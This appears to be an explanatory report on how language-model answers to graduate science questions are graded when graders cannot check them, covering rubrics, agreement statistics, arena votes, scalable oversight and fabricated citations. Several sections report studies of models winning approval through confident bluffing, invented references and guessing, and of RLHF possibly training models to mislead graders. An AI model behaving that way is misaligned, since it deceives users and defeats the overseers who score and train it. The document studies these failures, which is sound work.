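# Grading language models on graduate-level science when the evaluator cannot check the answer

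## What does it take to grade a science answer?

Researchers test a language model's scientific ability by asking it questions and grading the answers. At graduate level, the grading is the hard part because few people know enough to do it. An expert grader is trained in the question's field, usually with a doctorate or close to one. A non-expert grader can be just as capable but is trained in a different field, and often cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well. Many evaluations now use a model grader, a second language model that scores the first one's answers.

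A problem in quantum field theory shows the difficulty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, put it to 39 models as part of a set of 75. Physicists draw particle processes as Feynman diagrams, and each diagram stands for an integral over momentum that may come out infinite. The task is to find the "superficial degree of divergence" D, which measures how fast the integral grows at large momentum. The theory has d dimensions, and in it a fermion (a particle like the electron) interacts with a massive vector particle (roughly, a heavy photon). The diagram has V vertices, F external fermion lines and W external vector lines. Here are two answers:

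- Answer 1: D = d + (d − 1)V − dW − ½(d − 1)F
- Answer 2: D = d + ½(d − 2)V − ½dW − ½(d − 1)F

The two answers look equally good to an outsider, but Answer 1 is wrong. It came from GPT-5.6-Luna, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026 and that solved 94.7% of the set. A specialist would check how the model counted lines. Every vertex joins one vector line, and each internal line joins two vertices, so twice the number of internal vector lines plus W must equal V. GPT-5.6-Luna counted each internal line once. Testing the formula on the second-simplest diagram, in which a fermion emits a vector particle and reabsorbs it, would expose the error. In four dimensions, D should be 3 for that diagram, and Answer 1 gives 7. The simplest diagram, a single vertex with no loops, would not expose the error because both answers correctly give zero.

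Answer 2 follows from the correct count, but a specialist would still check how it treats internal vector lines. Each internal line lowers D by two for an ordinary photon, but not for the vector particle in this problem. A model that used the familiar textbook formula would have subtracted the two anyway. Liu and colleagues found that errors of this kind, in which a model uses a textbook result instead of the one the problem calls for, made up 23.4% of failures among the better-scoring half of the models. In one case, Kimi K3 derived the requested charge correctly but then multiplied it by a constant to reach the conventional form, which made the final answer wrong.

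### Four ways to grade

The easiest method is to match the answer against an answer key, which records the correct answer before any model is tested. A computer program can do this, and the grader needs no knowledge of physics because the key's author already supplied it. But a correct answer can be written in many forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which physicists re-graded model answers on six benchmarks. In one case, a program had given zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal to it. Liu and colleagues used a more forgiving program that tests whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent. It accepted 68% of the answers from GPT-6.1-Sol, and a model grader accepted the rest.

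That second step, comparing the answer with a reference answer, is a different way of grading. The grader reads both and decides whether they are equivalent, which doesn't require being able to solve the problem but does require knowing which differences matter. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about the force between the ends of a stretched polymer. The model's formula had a minus sign and an exponential factor that the reference lacked, and the benchmark's grader marked it wrong. The reviewing physicist accepted it because the factor tends to one for the small extensions in question and the minus sign only indicates that the force is attractive. Sometimes the grader also has to return to the question. The scoring rules of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on theoretical physics research, require graders who find a mismatch to check both the answer and the reference against the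 problem statement.

A final answer can also match the reference when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Liu and colleagues report a case where Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct formula for a quantity called the central charge, although its own working would have led to the constant 2. Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct final answers had derivations that did not support them. Whether such an answer should pass depends on what the evaluation is for, but a grader who sees only the final answer cannot make that decision.

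Longer answers usually call for a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes research-style problems from OpenAI's benchmark of that name, each with a ten-point rubric on which seven points count as a success. One chemistry item awards a full point for explaining what certain magnetic resonance signals reveal about a molecule's electrons, and half a point for identifying the signals "without clear connection" to that explanation. The grader has to know enough chemistry to recognise the explanation in unfamiliar words and judge whether the connection is clear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that grading with a rubric is less objective than checking a single number. *What a difference two years make* (2026), a study of AI-assisted exam scoring, similarly notes that human graders in physics can differ systematically in how much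 partial credit they give even when their scores correlate strongly. Rubric authors also struggle to foresee every response, and graders must rely on their own knowledge to judge a valid approach that the rubric omits.

A grader relying on unaided judgement has only the question and the answer, so they must solve the problem themselves or follow the model's argument closely enough to find any flaw in it. Solving a problem can take hours; Wang and colleagues designed their research problems to take a scientist at least three to five. Specialists can grade consistently when the errors are glaring. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), two experts gave nearly the same marks out of ten to long model answers about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics. But a degree in the right discipline may not be enough. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered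 600 chemistry questions without seeing the source papers and averaged 73.3%, while one of them reached 94.1% within his own domain. These scores measure answering rather than grading, but a chemist who would have picked a wrong answer is unlikely to mark a model down for picking it.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much graders depend on the recorded answer. Six models graded answers to Taiwanese school-exam questions, and Lin measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the choice of grader. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the detailed criteria added nothing measurable. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose. The graders still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve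 themselves, but largely stopped doing so on questions that only the official answer could settle. Without a reference, Lin writes, "grading turns back into answering". The study used school questions and no human graders, so the numbers may not carry over to graduate science, but graders there should also have to supply the answer themselves when they have no reference.

All four methods judge one answer at a time. Another common set-up is to have graders pick the better of two answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) consider this of limited use for many open-ended tasks. It falls short for science because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

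### Who knows the answer

Which of these methods an evaluator can use depends on what is known about the question. Often the answer is on record, as in the field theory set, and the evaluator can use any of the four, although recorded answers are sometimes wrong.

In other cases the evaluator has not been given an answer, but an available expert could work it out. Ansari and colleagues did this with CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics whose official solutions are not public. Their specialists solved the problems independently and then compared the models' answers with their own, which in effect moved the questions into the first group. The team covered only 56 of the 70 problems because it lacked experts in the remaining subfields.

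Some questions have never been answered, so no one can write an answer key for them. An expert may still be able to judge a proposed answer, because following a proof is usually easier than finding one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 such questions, mostly in science and technology, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Model graders passed 144 answers from the models of the time. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of those and judged 10 correct.

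### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false fail is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. Nie and colleagues measured both by having model graders judge 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, with the key hidden. Their most precise grader combined two 2025 models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and passed an answer only if both approved it at every stage. The published percentages imply these counts:

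| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 16 | 24 (false passes) | 40 |
| Grader fails it | 49 (false fails) | 411 | 460 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. The grader's verdict was right on 427 of the 500 answers, or 85.4%, which is less than the 87% it would have scored by failing every answer. A lenient grader has higher recall but lower precision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed only to judge correctness, passed 59 of the 65 correct answers but also 386 wrong ones.

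Precision depends on the share of answers that are correct as well as on the grader. The strict grader in the table passed about 25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If it kept those rates on a set where half the answers were correct, its precision would be about 82%. Precision on an easy test is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a hard one.

False passes matter most to someone who intends to act on the passed answers, and Nie and colleagues designed their graders to avoid them. Someone who wants a fair score for the model also has to worry about false fails. Ansari and colleagues audited 250 rejected answers on four benchmarks and found that 95 were correct answers to sound questions with sound references. The audit covered only rejections, so it did not measure how many wrong answers the same graders passed.

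All of this presumes that somebody knows which answers are correct. Where nobody does, evaluators often fall back on asking whether two graders agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader passes 80% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each grader had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement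 would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a difference with real graders too. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two physicists independently reviewed 196 cases and attributed each rejection to the model, the grader or the benchmark. They agreed on 140 cases, or 71%. If both used the three labels in roughly the proportions of the final verdicts, kappa is about 0.46. Even a high kappa would not show that the verdicts are correct, because two graders with the same gap in their knowledge can agree on a wrong one.

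### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), and *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines its aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Grading graduate-level science is an instance because the non-expert grader is the weaker party and must pass or fail work they could not have produced. These judgements matter beyond test scores because developers also train models on them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as supplying accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*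 (2025) addresses tasks that are beyond any single expert as well. Science questions are convenient for studying scalable oversight because an expert can often establish afterwards whether the non-expert graded correctly. Researchers have therefore built experiments that place non-experts between a model and an expert.

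## Why do general-purpose evaluations break down when the grader lacks the knowledge?

One of the best-known ways to compare language models uses neither an answer key nor an expert. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question and two models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for the better answer, calls it a draw or rejects both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors learn the models' names only after voting. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA.

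A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a rating R for each language model, chosen so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. An answer's correctness affects the ratings only if it affects the votes.

Other evaluations have graders rate each answer on its own, often from 1 to 5, for general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy or clarity. The same criteria apply to a cake recipe and an answer about protein folding, so one group of graders can rate both.

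General-purpose evaluations work well when the person judging can recognise a good answer. Someone who asks for a shorter version of their own cover letter can see whether they got one, and a programmer can run the code. The person who asked may even be the best judge available because, as Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search Arena*, only the user knows the intent behind the question.

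Voters are less dependable when an answer can be plainly right or wrong. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics questions with a definite answer from LMArena votes cast between April and July 2025. They had two language models mark every answer and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the models agreed. In 23% of these pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong, and the right one won only 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations involving discounts, taxes or square roots, many of which they could have checked with a calculator.

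When both answers were right, voters still named a winner 56% of the time, which is reasonable if one answer explained the solution better. Voters also named a winner 79% of the time on more than a thousand prompts that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", which is harder to defend.

### What graders use in place of knowledge

A grader who cannot check the content can still see how an answer looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured how much appearance mattered in about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, controlling for which model wrote each answer and for several style features at once. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 8% for length and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. An 11% increase in odds turns an even contest into 53 to 47, so no single feature decides many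 votes, but a model can gain from several together. Bold text mattered about as much on science and technology questions as on others.

These figures could mean that style misled people, or that better models also organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

References are a more worrying cue because readers treat them as evidence. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on models that can search the web and found that answers with more citations won more often. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones did.

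Votes show only which answer won, so *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how graders reach their judgements. The study's six researchers all work in communication technology. One collected answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat) and removed the chatbots' names, three graded the answers, and two analysed the grading. The first round had ten prompts about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and the second had seven about everyday problems, such as a delayed bus. In both rounds the graders gave scores from 1 to 5. The third round had six prompts designed to mislead, several of them about things that do not exist, and the graders only reported any errors they noticed.

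The graders tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or the links were broken. They also confused the criteria, for example by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth. For one answer to a question about planning a train journey, one grader gave the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score, and the third the highest.

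One of the misleading prompts asked what had changed in a new UNESCO charter on AI education, which does not exist. Gemini pointed this out but still listed changes, and none of the three graders reported the problem. Gemini also described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place and supported them with credible references about related topics.

Three graders and 23 prompts are too few to estimate how often such lapses happen. The study also had no better-informed graders for comparison, and none of its questions came from graduate science, where a step in a derivation is far harder to check than a false claim about a UNESCO charter. The study is still useful because it shows these habits in experienced academics who knew they were looking for errors.

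Confident wording has a similar effect. Oliveira and colleagues cite 2025 research by Steyvers and others in which phrases such as "I am sure" increased people's trust in an answer. Longer answers did too, even when they were less accurate. These cues can mislead graders because language models write wrong answers as fluently as correct ones.

### Votes from scientists and doctors

If people rely on these cues because they lack knowledge, voters who know the subject should rely on them less. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this for science. Its voting site gathered 20,832 votes from researchers on questions about the research literature, such as the current difficulties in characterising large RNA molecules. The first 102 participants had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. The table compares SciArena's results with those from Search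 Arena, where anyone can vote. A positive number means that answers with more of the feature tended to win, and a negative number means that they tended to lose.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not support the claim | 0.273 | −0.154 |
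| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The most telling difference is in the third row, where members of the public rewarded citations that did not support the claim, while researchers penalised them. Some of the other differences may come from the sites rather than the voters, because SciArena removes bold text and bullet points before voters see the answers and gives both models the same retrieved papers.

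Even among scientists, knowledge of the particular topic matters. Three of SciArena's authors reviewed 150 votes cast by the wider research community. They could not judge 17 because the content was unfamiliar, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

Experts do not always use the knowledge they have. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site open only to clinicians, which had collected 1,571 votes by November 2025. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of those votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Some clinicians may have found both answers accurate and chosen between them on other grounds. But in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of ten experts who questioned a system about scholarly papers, only one expert set out to check whether the system's citations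 were correct.

### How the worse model can win

A grader's mistakes can do more than blur the scores. They can put the models in the wrong order. Suppose that a grader passes or fails each answer. Let a be the model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the grader passes, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader passes. The passed answers then consist of a·s that are correct and (1 − a)·f that are wrong, so

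observed score = a·s + (1 − a)·f

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 60% right and Model B gets 50% right. The grader has no training in the field but accepts 95% of correct answers from either model (s = 0.95). A's mistakes often look wrong, and the grader passes 30% of them. B presents its mistakes at length with many references, and the grader passes 70% of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
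|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 500 |
| Correct answers passed | 570 | 475 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong answers passed | 120 | 350 |
| Observed score | 69% | 82.5% |
| Share of passed answers that are correct | 83% | 58% |

B is less accurate but scores 13.5 points higher. A user who relied on the answers the grader passed would be misled 17% of the time with A and 42% with B.

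B can overtake A without an extreme value of f. With the other numbers unchanged, it does so once the grader passes more than 43% of B's mistakes. An expert grader who passed 5% of A's mistakes and 10% of B's would still be twice as likely to pass a mistake from B, but would rank the models correctly, with scores of 59% for A and 52.5% for B.

The formula is equivalent to f + a(s − f). If s and f are the same for both models, the more accurate one still scores higher as long as the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the gap between them shrinks. If the grader passed 70% of both models' mistakes, the ten-point difference in accuracy would appear as 2.5 points. The most lenient model grader described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 91% of correct answers and 89% of wrong ones. At those rates the difference would be 0.2 points, far too small to detect in most tests.

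In practice f probably differs, because models differ in the features that sway graders. When Oliveira and colleagues asked about passengers' rights after a bus delay, Gemini answered in 1,551 words and Le Chat in 386. Developers can also train a model to win votes. In April 2025, LMArena complained that Meta had not made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such training may well make answers more useful, but where voters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, it can also make the wrong ones more convincing.

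### Why more graders do not help

Hiring more non-expert graders reduces random error. The standard error of B's score falls from about 4 points with 100 independent judgements to 0.4 points with 10,000. But the score stays at 82.5%, so the extra graders only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

A majority vote can make the ranking worse. Suppose five graders judge each answer independently, with the same pass rates as before, and an answer passes if at least three accept it. The panel would pass 84% of B's mistakes, up from 70%, and only 16% of A's, down from 30%, so A would score 66% and B would score 92%. Real graders tend to be misled by the same cues, so their errors are not independent. A real panel would therefore behave more like a single grader, and it would still not correct the ranking.

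Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes a real panel whose ratings were consistent but disagreed with those of experts. Five crowd workers and three experts rated the same 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. The crowd workers' average ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error, but their correlation with the experts' ratings was only between 0.01 and 0.07. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary. The crowd's ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on the system, so they were useless for ranking systems.

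Narayanan does not establish that the experts were right. The experts also rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. And summarising the news is very different from graduate science. But an evaluator who had hired only the crowd workers and checked only their consistency would have found nothing wrong.

### Where general evaluation still works

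Votes do carry information about ability, including scientific ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with tests that do not use votes. Its rank correlation was 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, and 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adjusting the ranking for style did not raise either correlation. The likely reason is that models that explain things well also tend to know more, at least among models that range from weak to strong.

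Crowd workers' judgments are less useful for choosing between two models of similar strength. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined comparisons between six models, with each comparison judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These disagreements largely cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. But two of the models were so close that they had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching from one group to the other would have an 86% chance of changing the order.

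LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1460 and Grok 4.1 was rated 1465 on general prompts, but on the hardest prompts from expert users the ratings were 1545 and 1440. By the formula at the start of this section, Opus 4.5 would win about 49% of votes against Grok 4.1 on general prompts and 65% on expert ones. The questions changed along with the voters, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the voters' knowledge. Someone choosing a model for specialist work would still have learned little from the general ranking.

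General evaluation also measures things that experts may judge badly. A specialist can find an explanation clear because they already understand the subject. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five physicians rated answers to patients' medical questions for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on. The lay people also rated trustworthiness, which helps show what people trust but is weak evidence that the answers are reliable.

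Non-experts can also look up whether a cited paper exists, when an experiment took place or what a compound's melting point is. If they do, they can grade such claims nearly as well as an expert. In Search Arena, answer length mattered about half as much on questions that only required finding a fact, although this may be because people prefer short answers to short questions.

Searching works when somebody has published the answer in a form the grader can recognise. But graduate-level questions often ask for a result that applies only under the conditions stated in the problem. A careful non-expert who looked up the textbook formula for the field theory problem in the previous section would probably mark the correct answer wrong.

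## Why do fabricated answers look right, and how are they caught?

Looking things up is more useful against a fabricated answer, which rests on invented facts, sources, data or reasoning steps presented as established. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. A language model writes an invented reference the same way it writes a real one, so both have the same format and confident tone.

### Four kinds of fabrication

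The easiest fabrication to expose is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Often, though, only part of the reference is false. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but four wrong authors. The reference also gave the paper's first page as 974, but no paper in that volume starts there. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that models are most accurate on titles and least accurate on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers.

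A model can also cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain. To catch this, the grader has to find the relevant passage and understand it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, by Anna Martin-Boyle and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and NASA, gives several examples. When asked about one paper's test results, a system gave differences of under 2% and up to 16%, but the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article.

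Invented data and mechanisms may come with no reference, so the grader has to know the subject or find a source independently. The same system said that a diffractive optic works by "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", when it works by diffraction. In another answer it misread "BVI noise", the sound of a helicopter blade hitting swirling air, as noise from a "Boundary Value Problem", and gave an explanation that was consistent with the misreading but wrong about the physics.

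A fabrication is hardest to expose when the model presents a difficult step as standard, with a phrase such as "it is well known that". The grader must work out whether the step holds, which may be as hard as answering the question.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a chemist asks whether hydrogen tunnels when a certain iron catalyst removes it from a hydrocarbon. Tunnelling is a quantum effect in which a particle passes through an energy barrier instead of going over it, and light particles do it more readily than heavy ones. Chemists test for it by replacing hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier isotope, and measuring how much the reaction slows down. A model might answer as follows (the answer and its sources are made up for illustration):

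> No. Deuterium slows the reaction by a factor of 5.2 at 25 °C (Keller and Osei, 2019), and the factor is the same at 60 °C (Marsh, 2021). By the standard argument, a factor below 7 rules out tunnelling.

An expert could start by searching two databases for Marsh (2021), which would take about two minutes and show that there is no such paper.

Keller and Osei (2019) does exist, but its factor of 5.2 is for a manganese catalyst. An expert could find this in five minutes, or in 15 by reading the whole paper, the reading time that *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) assumes for a scientist.

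The figure for 60 °C now has no source, and the expert can also test it with a five-minute calculation. In the simplest theory without tunnelling, the logarithm of the factor is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, so a factor of 5.2 at 25 °C should fall to about 4.4 at 60 °C. A factor that stays the same is, if anything, a sign of tunnelling, so the invented figure counts against the answer's own conclusion.

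The "standard argument" is wrong too. Seven is roughly the largest factor chemists expect at room temperature without tunnelling, so a much larger one suggests tunnelling. A smaller one doesn't rule it out, because the factor might have been only 3 to 5 without tunnelling. A specialist would see this within a minute. A non-expert who looked it up would find 7 in a textbook and probably consider the step confirmed.

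These rough time estimates add up to between 10 and 25 minutes for a three-sentence answer. Discovering that the cited paper was missing required no knowledge of chemistry, but the argument would have been wrong even with a real reference. The conclusion might still be true despite the faulty reasoning.

### What experts overlook

Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns. Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then questioned the system about their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist based on the patterns.

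All ten scientists noticed without prompting that the system had misunderstood something in their papers. Only one noticed invented citation details, and that was because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the study's table, although its text lists only five. Some of the improvement may have come from looking twice, since no group took a second look without the checklist. The system ran on Mixtral, a small model from 2023, so its errors are weak evidence about current models, but the scientists' habits have probably changed less than the models have.

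Peer reviewers miss invented references too. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 and confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them (*Hallucination Detector*, 2026). *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a similar scan of submissions to another conference, ICLR, found 50 with invented citations that reviewers had not flagged. Referees did complain about citations in First Proof, a trial of AI systems on research mathematics.

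Even someone looking for the problem can miss it. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who studies AI in health care, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent them. A journal editor still found an invented one, as Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages of a language model's training encourage fabrication. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false statements should be at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones in an even mix.

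A model can easily tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but it has difficulty with birthdays, which don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

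Page numbers and DOIs are like birthdays in this respect, which would explain why models get them wrong more often than titles. We would also expect models to invent more references on obscure topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a study by Linardon and others in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. This is a problem for graduate-level science, because the topics with the least literature also tend to have the fewest expert graders.

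In the second stage, developers train the model to give better answers, and they judge their progress partly by test scores. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can reliably answer 60 of the questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right by luck and scores about 70. It also gives about 30 wrong answers, which the score doesn't show.

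Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) The guessing model's score falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious model still has 60.

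Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". Several also used model graders, which may occasionally give a point to a convincing bluff.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores, but to measure how much of today's fabrication comes from scoring, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under both scoring rules.

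### Why being convincing pays

Developers also train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer confident, fluent answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says they often do, the reward model learns that preference too.

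*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes mistakes harder to catch. The study used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded the first model. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience graded the second model. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

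The table shows how often graders passed a wrong answer before and after RLHF, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Source of the reward | False passes before | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

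Graders approved more of the models' answers, although the models became hardly any more accurate. In one case, the trained model used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals. The grader commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model did not see the passages at all.

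Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, full passages and other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the human grading or the other two versions, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not had the full passages either.

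The false passes in the table did happen, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and their corrected run suggests this might happen when the reward model doesn't have the passage, because it can then reward answers only for sounding correct, not for being correct. A non-expert who rates graduate-level science is in much the same position. But the missing text can't be the whole explanation, because when Chandna and colleagues removed it again and kept the newer model, accuracy stopped improving but didn't fall.

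### Good answers with invented evidence

A model's answer can show good knowledge of a subject and still contain invented evidence. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, November 2025) presents a benchmark based on questions that people had asked a climate chatbot. Six academics, five of them climate scientists who had held leading roles in major assessment reports, chose the questions and edited a rubric for each one. Another 40 climate researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, wrote most of the human answers with AI help and compared answers in pairs.

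Huebscher and colleagues tested six models from 2025. The models could not search the web, but their instructions required a link for every piece of evidence. The best models matched or exceeded the knowledge and presentation of people with PhD-level training. Their answers also ranked above those that experts had written with help from a weaker model. But the models invented 10% to 25% of their reference links. When the instructions also required images, they invented 50% to 80% of the image links.

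A model that knows a subject well can still give bad citations. Of the five sources of answers the researchers compared, OpenAI's o3 was in a near tie for the highest rating on knowledge but had the lowest rating on citations. It invented about a quarter of its links.

A rubric can make this worse. CLINB's model grader often gave high scores to unsupported claims if they matched the rubric. Without the rubric, it was stricter about ignoring such claims.

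The instructions probably caused many of the fabricated references, because a model that cannot search but must provide a link has to recall one or make one up. When Naser tested ten models on questions that didn't ask for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal one.

Models make fewer such errors when they can read their sources, but they still draw wrong conclusions from them. Kosmos, a research system made by the company Edison Scientific, reads about 1,500 papers in a run and analyses data with its own code. Its reports cite a paper or a piece of code for every statement. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's sources. The published percentages imply these counts:

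| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Scientific literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so an unjustified step can go unnoticed in them even when the data and the papers are real. The audit included only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The audit tested whether each statement was true, not whether the cited source supported it, so we can't tell from it how many of the 21 errors were fabrications.

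### How often models invent references

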